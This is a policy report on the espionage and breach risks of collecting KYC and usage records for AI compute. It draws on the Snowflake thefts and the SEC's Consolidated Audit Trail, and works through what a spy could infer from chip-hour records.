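Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations were notified that they were potentially exposed. News reports often give this as the number of victims, but the thieves may have stolen from fewer. The known victims include Ticketmaster and Santander, a Spanish bank. AT&T said in July 2024 that the thieves had copied records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers, covering about six months of 2022. The thieves had used a password to take the same sort of records that Chinese hackers were getting from telephone companies by breaking into routers.

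The thieves wanted money, so they advertised the data on criminal forums and tried to extort the companies. Mandiant thought they were a small group, perhaps based in North America, with at least one collaborator in Turkey. One of them was allegedly a 26-year-old software engineer in Ontario, and the group made more than $2 million, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*. A foreign intelligence service could have used the same passwords and would have had no reason to advertise what it took.

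### Why separate customers shared one weakness

A ticket seller, a bank and a telephone company have different staff, offices and networks, so a flaw in one company's security would not normally help a thief steal from the others. But all three kept data behind the same login system. Snowflake let each customer decide whether to require a second factor, and many didn't. Once the thieves knew that a password was often enough, they could try every Snowflake password they had.

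A customer without a second factor was also relying on every employee with a login to keep their password safe. Suppose a company gives 50 people access, and each has a 1 percent chance of having lost a password to an infostealer over the past few years. The chance that all 50 passwords are safe is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that an attacker could get in with a stolen one. With a second factor, a stolen password alone would usually not be enough to log in.

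The Snowflake thefts were therefore a common-cause failure, like the unpatched routers that Salt Typhoon exploited. Investigators took time to recognise them as one campaign. The first known attack was on 14 April 2024, and Mandiant began investigating one theft five days later, but it did not identify several affected Snowflake customers until mid-May. In June, Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require a second factor, and in October it made one the default for people using new accounts.

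Criminals still use this approach elsewhere. Google Cloud describes a group that has targeted dozens of organisations since early 2026, mainly through Microsoft 365 and the login service Okta. *Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a hacker claimed to have taken millions of records from the Microsoft cloud accounts of several large companies, including McDonald's and Vodafone. The hacker's claim is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern.

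### Which breach resembles the theft of KYC files

Snowflake's customers could have protected themselves by requiring a second login factor, but Microsoft's customers could only notice the use of a stolen signing key afterwards. A developer whose ownership papers and stated purpose sit in a cloud company's KYC file is likewise unable to prevent a theft from the provider, and is less able to detect one. The State Department could buy a log that showed who opened its mailboxes, whereas a developer normally cannot see who opens the provider's file on it.

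The closest comparison may be with the intrusions into Microsoft's own corporate systems. A compliance team would probably keep ownership charts and letters from customers in the company's email and shared folders, and hackers have got into both at Microsoft. Storm-0558 searched its internal documents in 2021. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that another group, which the US government has attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been reading sensitive corporate email. That group got in by guessing the password of an old test account with no second factor, and later reached some of Microsoft's source code. Nobody has reported that either group sought records about compute customers, but such records would have been worth looking for.

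Thefts like those in the Snowflake breach could still expose workload details. Cloud customers can usually log in and see their own usage and bills, so a spy with a developer's administrator password could learn how many chips that developer rents. This would work on only one developer at a time, and the developer could prevent it.

Cloud companies are also customers of other firms. If three providers hire the same company to check passports, or store their KYC files on the same data platform, their identity files are nominally dispersed but all depend on one supplier. A provider that left its account on such a platform without a second factor would repeat Ticketmaster's mistake and put its customers' identity files at risk.

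### How dispersed compute records are

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's estimates of each company's share of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The last column is a running total of the shares, starting with the largest, as a rough guide to how much a thief could reach by breaching the companies in order of size.

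| Company | Share of spending | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 26% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 45% |
| Google | 16% | 61% |
| Oracle | 4% | 65% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 69% |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 72% |

Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have about 2 percent each, and many others have about 1 percent each. The three leaders together had 63 percent a year earlier, after gaining about a point a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their combined share has since slipped a little, though rounding could account for some of the change.

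Identity files are more exposed than these shares suggest, because a developer that uses several clouds leaves a full copy with each. Suppose a developer picks two providers at random, with probability equal to market share. The chance that both are outside the top three is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15 percent, so a spy who stole from only Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have the identity files of about 85 percent of such developers. For developers using three providers, the figure is 94 percent. Real developers don't choose at random, but the large ones, which would interest a spy most, probably use the big clouds more than this calculation assumes.

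Workload details are harder to collect. The same three thefts would yield about 61 percent of the usage records, and for some developers the missing records might be the important ones, such as those for the cluster where they trained their newest model.

These are shares of all cloud infrastructure, which includes storage, databases and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Specialist providers probably have a larger share of AI compute than of the whole market, because they mostly rent out AI chips.

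### Specialist providers and resellers

The specialists, often called neoclouds, include CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda. Their combined revenue passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, triple the figure a year earlier, according to FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise*. That equals about 5 percent of what businesses spent on all cloud infrastructure the following quarter. CoreWeave, which had almost no cloud business two years before, was earning more than $1.5 billion a quarter by the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Two percent of the market in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $3.4 billion, so CoreWeave's quarterly revenue has probably doubled since.

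A company growing this fast has to hire its security staff while it builds its data centres. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, put some small providers in its lowest category in 2025 partly because they lacked SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two standard security certifications. A provider that hasn't completed a routine audit has probably not prepared for espionage either. But passing an audit doesn't mean that a company can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Equifax and Microsoft both had many auditors and were still breached.

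New companies, such as a neocloud founded in 2020, do have one advantage in that they have no old login systems to maintain. Microsoft designed its login system for personal accounts more than 20 years ago, and the 2023 breach arose partly from connecting it to a newer one. T-Mobile made a similar point about its newer network when it explained why it had resisted Salt Typhoon.

Specialists may also share weaknesses, since most rent out Nvidia chips and run Nvidia's software. In July 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, disclosed a flaw in an Nvidia tool that many AI clouds use to run different customers' jobs on one machine. A malicious customer could have broken out of its compartment and taken control of the machine, gaining access to other customers' data and models. KYC files would normally be stored elsewhere, but the intruder would have had a foothold inside the provider. The same flaw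 would have worked at many providers until they installed the fix.

Some of the new providers also compete with their customers. SpaceX and Anthropic both develop AI models, so a start-up that rented chips from SpaceX would give a rival its ownership documents and a record of its usage. It might prefer to trust an intermediary with them, even one that foreign spies would target.

Resellers buy compute from a larger company and rent it to their own customers. Large cloud companies also resell compute they buy from other providers. Microsoft, which has cloud customers of its own, accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. A reseller may know who the developer is, while the data centre operator may have only the reseller's name and the number of chips. This is a form of partitioning, although nobody designed it for security, and a spy would need records from both companies to connect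 the developer with its machines.

KYC rules tend to undo this separation. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, a data centre operator abroad has to find out who ultimately owns the customers using its chips, so knowing the reseller's name isn't enough. The obvious solution is for the reseller to give the operator its customers' ownership files. Both companies would then have those files, and the operator would also have the matching usage records.

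## The Consolidated Audit Trail: a central record of stock trades and the dispute over its personal data

American stockbrokers compete for customers much as cloud companies do, but they must report every order to one central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT is the closest existing equivalent to a compute-vetting intermediary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, ordered it so that investigators could follow one person's trades across many brokers. Brokers and privacy campaigners objected that it would attract hackers, and they largely won on personal data. The database no longer collects names or addresses, and it uses a code in place of each customer's Social Security number. Regulators must ask a broker for the name behind a code. This protects ordinary investors fairly well, but it would do much less for a large AI developer.

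### Why the SEC wanted a single record

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash". *Government in the Dark*, from the brokers' trade association SIFMA, describes the audit trail as the SEC's response. That is broadly right, but the SEC must have been working on the idea already, because it published its proposal only 20 days after the crash.

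Until then, investigators had pieced trades together from many sources, including exchange records and brokers' responses to requests known as "blue sheets". According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these was slow and prone to error. A broker may split an order, send the pieces to several exchanges and change some of them on the way, and the old records often had no common field to connect the pieces.

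Tying orders to one customer matters most when someone uses several brokers. Suppose a trader places orders through broker A to sell 50,000 shares, with no intention of selling. Other traders see the orders and the price drops from $10.00 to $9.90. The trader buys 5,000 shares through broker B at the lower price and then cancels the orders at A. This is spoofing, which is illegal, but A has seen only some cancelled orders and B only an ordinary purchase. A developer can similarly split a training run among three cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole run.

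### Who runs it and what brokers report

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The SEC required the stock and options exchanges to build the system jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers. These organizations, now 29 in total, own the database, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it.

Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events. Under that plan, brokers would also have reported each customer's name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and account number.

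The operator has always kept personal data apart from trades. It must also encrypt data, require a second login factor, and limit what each user can see and log their activity. But staff at the SEC and all 29 owners query the database and can download data to their organizations' own systems. The owners' security policies need only be "comparable" to the central system's. As at OPM, an intruder could try to get in through the outside users instead of attacking the database directly.

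### The objections

Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers and other financial firms, has called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that Iacovella fears state-sponsored hackers and warrantless surveillance by the American government. SIFMA has opposed the collection of personal data from the start. Brokers had other reasons to object, since they pay part of the bill and customers might blame them for a breach they couldn't have prevented, but those reasons don't make the security argument wrong.

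The argument gained force in September 2017. Equifax announced its breach on September 7, and on September 20 the SEC admitted that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, in 2016. Republicans in Congress pressed the SEC to delay the audit trail or keep personal data out of it, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana later introduced bills to keep the data out. Critics also often cited OPM as a federal agency that had failed to protect its own employees' records.

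Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, objected mainly to the surveillance. She thought the government should not record everyone's trades in case some turned out to be illegal. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that often sues regulators, challenged the system in court in 2024 on similar grounds.

Hacking and surveillance call for different remedies. Removing names from the database leaves less for hackers to steal, but it does not stop officials from watching a customer they have already identified. SIFMA told the SEC that a regulator who learns which investor a code identifies could follow that investor's trades indefinitely, without any evidence of wrongdoing. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public how to stop an official from using the system to monitor someone out of political hostility.

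The SEC argued that the security rules were stringent and that the system would lose much of its value if it couldn't connect a customer's trades. The agency conceded in 2016 that a breach could lead to identity theft. It eventually gave up most of the personal data but kept the link between a customer's trades.

### Replacing the Social Security number with a code

In March 2020, the SEC excused brokers from sending Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers, before they had begun reporting customer data. They still had to send names, addresses and birth years. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, also asked staff to recommend tighter security rules, according to Perkins Coie.

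The exchanges had worked out a substitute with security experts from SIFMA's member firms. It is set out in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) and works like this for a customer, Ann, who has accounts at brokers A and B:

1. Each broker puts Ann's Social Security number through SHA-256, a public formula that turns any input into a long string of characters. The same number always gives the same string, and nobody can run the formula backwards.
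2. Each broker sends the string to an isolated part of the central system, separately from Ann's other details. The strings from A and B match, so the system can tell that they belong to one customer.
3. The isolated part gives Ann a second code, say K7, which it doesn't share with the brokers.
4. The central system attaches K7 to Ann's accounts at A and B, and so to every order from either account.

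An investigator can now search for K7 and see the cancelled orders at A next to the purchase at B.

The formula is a weak safeguard because Social Security numbers have only nine digits. That allows a billion possibilities, and an ordinary graphics card can run them all through SHA-256 in about a second. A thief who stole the strings could then match each one to its number. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed this out to the SEC in 2025 and asked the operator to stop keeping the strings in that form. The exchanges replied that without the strings the system couldn't recognise a returning customer and would have to issue a new code with every report. They also said that only a few approved staff could get temporary access to the isolated part of the system. The SEC sided with the exchanges, so the safety of the numbers depends on the security of that part.

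The earlier theft of Equifax's data makes the problem worse. Whoever has that data has the names for 145.5 million Social Security numbers, and could therefore match most of the strings to names.

A spy might not need the strings. Regulators with the right access can type a Social Security number into the search tool and get the matching code. An intruder using one of their logins could enter an official's number from the Equifax data and see the official's trades. The system should record the search, but the record helps only if someone reads it.

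### Removing names and addresses

In January 2025 FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, called for the system to stop collecting retail investors' personal information. This was more telling than another complaint from brokers because FINRA owns the company that operates the database. On 10 February the SEC excused brokers from reporting names, addresses and birth years for American individuals. The SEC concluded in its Federal Register order that the benefits of collecting them no longer justified the risks. Peirce wrote that the SEC had "put the CAT on a diet", according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025).

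That relief was optional, and it didn't cover companies or most foreigners. In January 2026 the SEC extended it to every customer, removed the fields from the reporting system and approved deleting the personal data already on file.

| Record | 2016 plan | After March 2020 | After January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders and trades | Central system | Central system | Central system |
| Social Security number | Central system | Brokers; scrambled string in the central system | Brokers; scrambled string in the central system |
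| Date of birth | Central system | Brokers; year only in the central system | Brokers |
| Account number | Central system | Brokers | Brokers |
| Name and address | Central system | Central system | Brokers |

Under the 2016 plan, brokers also hold everything the table lists for them, because they need to know their own customers. The central copy of Ann's name was therefore a duplicate, and deleting it gave thieves one less place to find her name. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that the change would do little for privacy because hackers could still get the same details from brokers and banks. The SEC answered that it could at least remove the risk that the audit trail added. The SEC was right, but the benefit is limited because the largest brokers each have tens of millions of customers, and their records remain worth stealing.

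The SEC justified the change mainly by the risk of fraud, such as a criminal using a customer's details to get into an account. A foreign intelligence service might be more interested in the trades, which the audit trail still contains.

Trades can sometimes identify the person who made them. American company directors have to publish their dealings in their own company's shares, usually within two business days. Suppose a director of a chip maker reports selling 12,431 shares at $83.17 on 3 March. If only one code in the database is attached to a matching sale, a thief knows the code is the director's and can look up the director's other trades, including any large losses. This is another example of linkage value, with half of the information already public. The method wouldn't work on most investors, because they don't publish their trades.

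### How regulators now find out who a trader is

An investigator who suspects the person behind K7 first looks up K7 in the central system, which lists the brokers where K7 has accounts and each broker's identifier for the account. The investigator sends one of those identifiers to the matching broker and asks for the customer's name. One broker is usually enough, since the others should give the same name.

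Most requests go through the electronic version of the old blue sheets, and brokers have 10 business days to reply. The Financial Information Forum complained that one reply can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text. The forum expects more such requests now that names have left the central database. Dispersing the names has therefore caused more sensitive files to be sent, some with less protection than the database had. The SEC has urged the exchanges and brokers to build a better request system that would give regulators only the details they ask for.

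There is little evidence on how much investigators have lost. SEC staff said getting a name from a broker can take materially longer, but the delay generally doesn't impede investigations much. The exchanges said it would rarely matter. Better Markets thought the SEC would struggle to spot manipulation quickly and identify who was responsible. These are opinions, and the exchanges were also trying to cut costs. The SEC admitted that regulators can no longer search by name or address, and that they might have to drop or change some of their work because contacting brokers would take too long.

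Foreign customers are a bigger problem. Someone with two passports could give a different passport number to each broker and end up with two codes. Regulators used to catch this by comparing names, addresses and birth years. The SEC acknowledged that losing these details could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect American markets. It thinks the damage may be limited because the exchanges and FINRA tell brokers which identity document to use. The system also still marks foreign customers' trades as foreign.

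### What the change cost

The exchanges expected dropping the personal data to save $7 million to $9 million a year, at a one-time cost of $4.5 million to $5.5 million. The change should pay for itself within 10 months, not counting what brokers spend on altering their systems and answering more requests.

Most of the money goes on storing and processing trading records, and personal data was never the main expense. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but trading volumes grew far beyond what the planners expected, and the owners' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The saving on personal data is about 3 or 4 percent of that budget. After other cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. According to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026), the SEC allowed the operator in March 2026 to delete data more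 than three years old. This was one of those cuts, and it also reduced what a thief could take.

### The courts and the SEC's plan to take over

The only major court ruling so far came in 2025, when a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's formula for dividing the system's costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a new formula in March 2026, and the American Securities Association challenged it within days. In February 2026 a Texas court agreed to keep the civil-liberties case on hold until 15 July, so by the spring no judge had decided whether the system violates the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The removal of personal data makes that claim harder to win.

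On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same trades directly to the SEC or a company it appoints, and Congress would fund the system. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. The exchanges stay in charge until the SEC adopts a final rule. SIFMA had called for the takeover in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, arguing that the present owners had failed to control costs.

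Iacovella's association also welcomed the proposal, which is a little odd. In July it had cited leaked SEC case files as proof that personal data was at risk, according to Randall (2026) in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, yet it now supports giving the same agency direct custody of the country's trading records. The obvious explanation is that the records no longer include names and the brokers would stop paying. The proposal would at least make one body clearly responsible for security, a responsibility that 29 owners now share.

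### Whether anyone has broken in

No breach of the audit trail appears to be publicly known. Its opponents would surely have cited one in July 2026, but they pointed to the leaked case files instead.

The lack of a known breach is only weak evidence that the system is secure. It has collected trades for about six years, since 2020. If hackers had a 10 percent chance of getting in each year, the chance of six years without a breach would be 0.9^6, or 53 percent, so even a fairly risky system would more likely than not have a clean record. A breach could also have gone unnoticed, as the intrusion into Starwood's hotel bookings did for four years, and a spy would have no reason to advertise the data. The names were a target for even less time, since the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024 and the SEC began to withdraw the names seven months later.

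### How far the comparison with compute holds

The SEC changed the design without waiting for a disaster. Brokers with money and lobbyists pressed the SEC for years, and each time the agency asked whether it needed a particular piece of data, it found it could manage with less. Large AI developers and cloud companies could presumably press a compute-vetting intermediary in the same way.

A code hides a person's identity best when many people could match the record. The audit trail covers many millions of people and about 4.4 million companies and other organisations, so K7 could be almost anyone. Only a few companies rent 100,000 advanced chips, and anyone who follows the industry could guess most of their names from the number of chips and the dates. If providers kept the names, as brokers now do, the codes would therefore hide a small start-up much better than a leading developer, which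 a spy would most want to find.

Codes also work less well for companies than for people. Ann has one Social Security number for life, but a company can set up a subsidiary with its own tax number in days, and the subsidiary would get its own code. The audit trail already has this weakness. The exchanges counted 143,793 foreign organisations among the customers in it, and about three-quarters of them had neither an American employer number nor a legal entity identifier, the international standard code for companies. Checks on compute mostly target foreign-owned companies, some of which may be trying to hide their owners.

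The SEC also has legal powers that a compute-vetting intermediary lacks. American brokers must register with the SEC, record who their customers are and hand over the details on request, so the SEC could delete its own copy of the names and still expect to obtain a name within 10 business days. A data centre operator in Malaysia might answer an intermediary's request slowly or not at all. Even with its legal powers, the SEC needed 14 years from its first proposal to get the audit trail fully working, at more than four times the expected annual cost. An intermediary should be cheaper because it would handle far fewer records, but it would have to persuade rival companies in several countries to report to it.

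## A compute-vetting intermediary: what a foreign state could learn from it

A spy who broke into a compute-vetting intermediary could learn from a year of usage figures that a developer had trained a much larger model, roughly how large it was and when the training ended, months before the public knew. Ownership files and identity papers would help a foreign service choose people to recruit, and the intermediary's verdicts would show which customers had aroused suspicion. The spy would not find any AI models, since nobody proposes to store them there. Cloud companies already hold much of this information, and hackers have broken into regulators. An intermediary could keep far less than the full file, though each way of doing so makes its mistakes harder to find.

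### What each record would reveal

| Record | What a spy would gain | Already public? | How long it stays useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal identity | Which company or subsidiary rents from which cloud | Mostly | Years |
| Hidden owners | Who controls or funds the developer | Rarely | Until the shares change hands |
| Staff identity papers | People to recruit, follow or impersonate | Names often, home addresses seldom | Years, or for life in the case of birthplaces |
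| Contracts | Prices, and the capacity booked for coming years | Headline sums for the largest deals | Until the contract ends |
| Cluster size and location | Which building contains the developer's chips | Buildings usually, tenants sometimes | Years |
| Chip-hours over time | When the developer trains, and on what scale | Almost never | Months |
| Stated purpose | Unannounced products and government work | Not before launch | Months |
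| Risk verdicts | Which customers are under suspicion | No | Until the next review |

Ownership files are hard to get elsewhere. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, told the Commerce Department that ownership information is not public and is often commercially sensitive. Even for a listed company, the public can see only the direct shareholders. Egan and Heim, who proposed KYC checks on compute in 2023, hoped that a new federal duty to report owners would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. A spy who learned that an American developer's largest backer is a fund in Singapore, and that the family behind the fund owns property in Shanghai, would have somebody to put pressure on.

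The identity papers would cover key staff as well as owners. A place of birth can suggest which of them have relatives in China, and a government that has the OPM files could search those files for the same people. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies also record who logs in, from where and on what device. If an intermediary collected those records too, a thief could identify the employees who run a developer's chips and send them convincing fake emails. That might be the most damaging use of the collection, because those employees' accounts could give the thief access to the models.

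Contracts would help a foreign state predict a developer's computing capacity for the next year, while records of chip-hours only cover past use. Investors learned in March 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion, but the contract itself would show which chips arrive when. Locations are less secret, because researchers can estimate the size of large data centres from satellite photographs and building permits. They can't always tell who is renting which hall, though, and someone who wanted to bribe a technician or, in a war, cut the power would need to know the tenant.

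A foreign state may learn very little from the stated purpose. Egan and Heim ask only for a high-level overview, and a state would already know that a company selling language models trains them. It would learn more from an entry such as "speech recognition for a defence ministry".

Like the lists of tapped phones that telephone companies keep, the intermediary's verdicts would show who has drawn suspicion. A Chinese company that rents chips through a Malaysian subsidiary could use them to check whether its cover has worked. If the subsidiary is marked "passed", the company can carry on, and if it is marked "under review", the company can close it and start another. If the file also gives reasons, the company learns what to hide next time.

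### What a year of chip-hours reveals

Suppose a spy gets one developer's total usage for last year across all its clouds. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all the chips are H100s.

| Period | Chips in use | Chip-hours | Arrangement | Likely activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to April | 30,000 on average | 86 million | Many small groups | Experiments |
| 1 May to 29 July | 60,000 throughout | 130 million | One tightly linked cluster | The main training run |
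| 30 July to October | 20,000 on average | 45 million | Several groups | Refining and testing |
| November and December | 50,000 | 73 million | Six regions | Serving customers |

The second row stands out because it can be used to estimate the run's total operations. Running 60,000 chips for 90 days takes about 4.7 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 34 percent of their top speed, the run took 4.7 × 10^11 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.34, or about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

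Heim and colleagues give the same chip count, number of days and percentage as an example of a 10^26-operation run. At the H100's rated speed, about 38,000 chips would be enough, so their chip count seems somewhat high.

The spy doesn't know the 34 percent figure. If the true figure is between 25 and 45 percent, the run took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^26 operations. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a new generation of model from an update, since a new generation generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last, according to Heim and colleagues. If the developer's previous model took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, this one is probably a new generation.

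The model's size is harder to guess. DeepMind published a rule of thumb in 2022 that a developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Together with the total compute, these ratios give about 1.1 trillion parameters and 23 trillion tokens. The spy shouldn't put much trust in this estimate, because developers often train a smaller model for longer so that it's cheaper to run, and many models use only some of their parameters at a time.

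The dates may be more useful to a foreign state than the size. Training ended on 29 July and the model went on sale in November, so for three months a finished model sat on an identifiable cluster while hardly anyone outside the company knew it existed. A state with these records would know when and where to try to steal the model, or, if it only wanted to keep up, could warn its own developers what was coming. After November, the figures would mainly help it track how fast the company was growing.

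Less detailed records would reveal much less. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total usage could be two to four times what it uses for training, because of experiments and false starts. A spy who had only the yearly total of 334 million chip-hours would have to divide it by two to four to estimate the training compute. Allowing for the same uncertainty about efficiency, the spy would get a range of 0.7 to 2.7 × 10^26 operations, with no dates. An intermediary that only needs to know whether a customer has crossed a threshold could therefore keep running totals and discard the daily figures.

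Even daily figures contain nothing about the developer's methods or data, and a failed run looks much like a successful one. The figures can also stay the same from day to day, because a developer that reserves 60,000 chips for three years pays for all of them every hour, whatever it does with them. To see what such a customer is doing, an intermediary would have to ask for and hold measurements of power use or network traffic, which are considerably more revealing than a bill. Heim and colleagues say many providers already collect these measurements.

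### How small the pool might be

If the threshold is high, few customers will cross it. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use far less than the threshold, a few to use far more, and hardly any to fall in between.

Suppose 40 developers qualify, and each names ten people and uses five cloud providers. The identity files would then cover 400 people, compared with 21.5 million in the OPM background files. A year of daily usage records would take up 40 × 5 × 365 = 73,000 rows, or a spreadsheet of a few megabytes. The Equifax intruders took weeks to send out the data they stole, but a thief could send this whole spreadsheet as one email attachment, so an alarm for unusually large transfers would not catch the theft.

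A small collection is also easier to guard. A dozen people could look after it on a few computers with no internet connection, which a credit bureau couldn't do because it answers lenders all day. But cloud providers would still need a way to deliver the usage figures, and staff would be tempted to email the spreadsheet to one another.

The pool stays small only if the intermediary ignores small customers, but catching projects split across providers seems to require tracking them too. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting impractical. If the threshold is just above what today's largest models take, and the next generation takes ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few companies rent out chips on that scale. This argument works for the largest runs, but not for a run only 20 percent over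 the threshold, which two providers could share, or for the BIS rule, whose threshold is far lower.

### Evidence that spies want information about AI developers

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips, data centres and software Google uses to train AI models, and prosecutors argued that he meant to benefit China. The case is good evidence that information about computing infrastructure, not only finished models, is worth stealing. It is weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, because Ding was also trying to build his own company.

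Suppliers are targets too. Proofpoint, an email-security company, reported in July 2025 that several groups it linked to China had sent malicious emails that spring to Taiwanese chip companies and to financial analysts who follow the industry. Analysts are a more useful target for someone who wants to know who is buying what than for someone who wants chip designs. A compute-vetting intermediary would know much more about those purchases than any analyst.

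No state is publicly known yet to have stolen compute customers' KYC files. The closest known case, a theft of AI customers' details, was probably the work of ordinary criminals.

In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, a company that measures how people use websites. OpenAI had been using it on the site where programmers manage their access to its models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen data may have included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and account numbers. It didn't include passwords, payment details, identity documents or records of how much customers used the models. In December OpenAI added that the theft had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had contacted its help centre.

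The Record reports that the hackers got in through fraudulent text messages ("smishing"). Mixpanel noticed the attack on 8 or 9 November but didn't give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI warned customers to expect convincing fake emails, stopped using Mixpanel and began checking its other suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *ShinyHunters claims theft of Pornhub Premium user data in extortion attempt* (2025) reports that in December a criminal group, ShinyHunters, said it had data on paying users of Pornhub, which had also used Mixpanel. Mixpanel denied being the source of that data.

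The stolen details were much less sensitive than those in a KYC file. But they identified people and organisations building products on OpenAI's models, and the thief got them without breaking into OpenAI. If an intermediary used a similar service on the page where developers upload their documents, a thief could learn who was applying without accessing the documents.

Leaving the checks to cloud companies wouldn't avoid this problem. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers would have to hire outside firms to verify identity documents, because their own sign-up systems can't do it. If a few such firms served most of the industry, they would in effect be intermediaries.

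### Whether the checks are worth the risk

Several groups raised the danger of theft when Commerce proposed its KYC rule in 2024. ITIF, a technology think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that hackers might target cloud companies to get scans of identity documents. It also worried that reports on AI training could expose customers' trade secrets. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* raised the same risk from foreign adversaries and pointed out that European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need.

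These groups were objecting to collection by each cloud company separately, although critics of central databases could also quote their comments. If the groups are right, dispersed files attract spies too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks, plus secure systems to store the documents for years after a customer leaves. That helps the case for an intermediary, because hundreds of small companies would probably do this worse than one well-funded body.

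A more basic objection is that the checks don't work, in which case no risk of theft is justified. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president, concluded in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that making cloud companies verify foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce hacking from American servers. According to The Record's summary, the panel reasoned that state hackers would easily get round the checks and that demand for stolen identities would grow. The panel also considered having cloud companies report suspicious customers, as banks do, but nobody had told it how the government would protect those reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) likewise called identity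 checks "a mere inconvenience" to sophisticated states. The institute preferred a consortium in which cloud companies cooperate against abuse.

Most of these critics represent or advise companies that would have had to pay for the checks. They are still probably right about hackers, who need one cheap server for a week and can rent it with a stolen credit card. A customer renting 60,000 chips would need more than a false name. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, which already wants to know who will pay. The customer would need a company with a plausible history and a great deal of money. A government could create one, so the checks would make evasion slower and more expensive but would not rule it out. At the BIS threshold of about 760 chips, the rent is only about $1.1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour, and a convincing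 front company is much easier to arrange.

On privacy, Egan and Heim also reply that a provider can do the checks with billing information it already has, such as chip type, hours and kind of cluster, and never needs to look at a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues agree that this is enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its size. They suggest that providers tell the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would not receive most records.

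This answers the fear that checks would expose a developer's code, but is much less reassuring about espionage. A spy could recognise a training run from the same figures a regulator would use, as the example above shows. The records are not safe where they are now, either. Heim and colleagues judge that ordinary good practice at a cloud company and its customer is "almost certainly inadequate" against state hackers, and they want the government to set higher standards for providers that can train the largest models. If providers report only suspicious customers, the government will hold a short list of suspects, which is the part of the records a foreign intelligence service would most like to see.

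### Leaving the records with a regulator

A regulator could do the checking itself, which would avoid the need for a new organisation. It can also compel answers and hear appeals. But two breaches in the US financial system suggest that regulators struggle to protect other people's confidential information.

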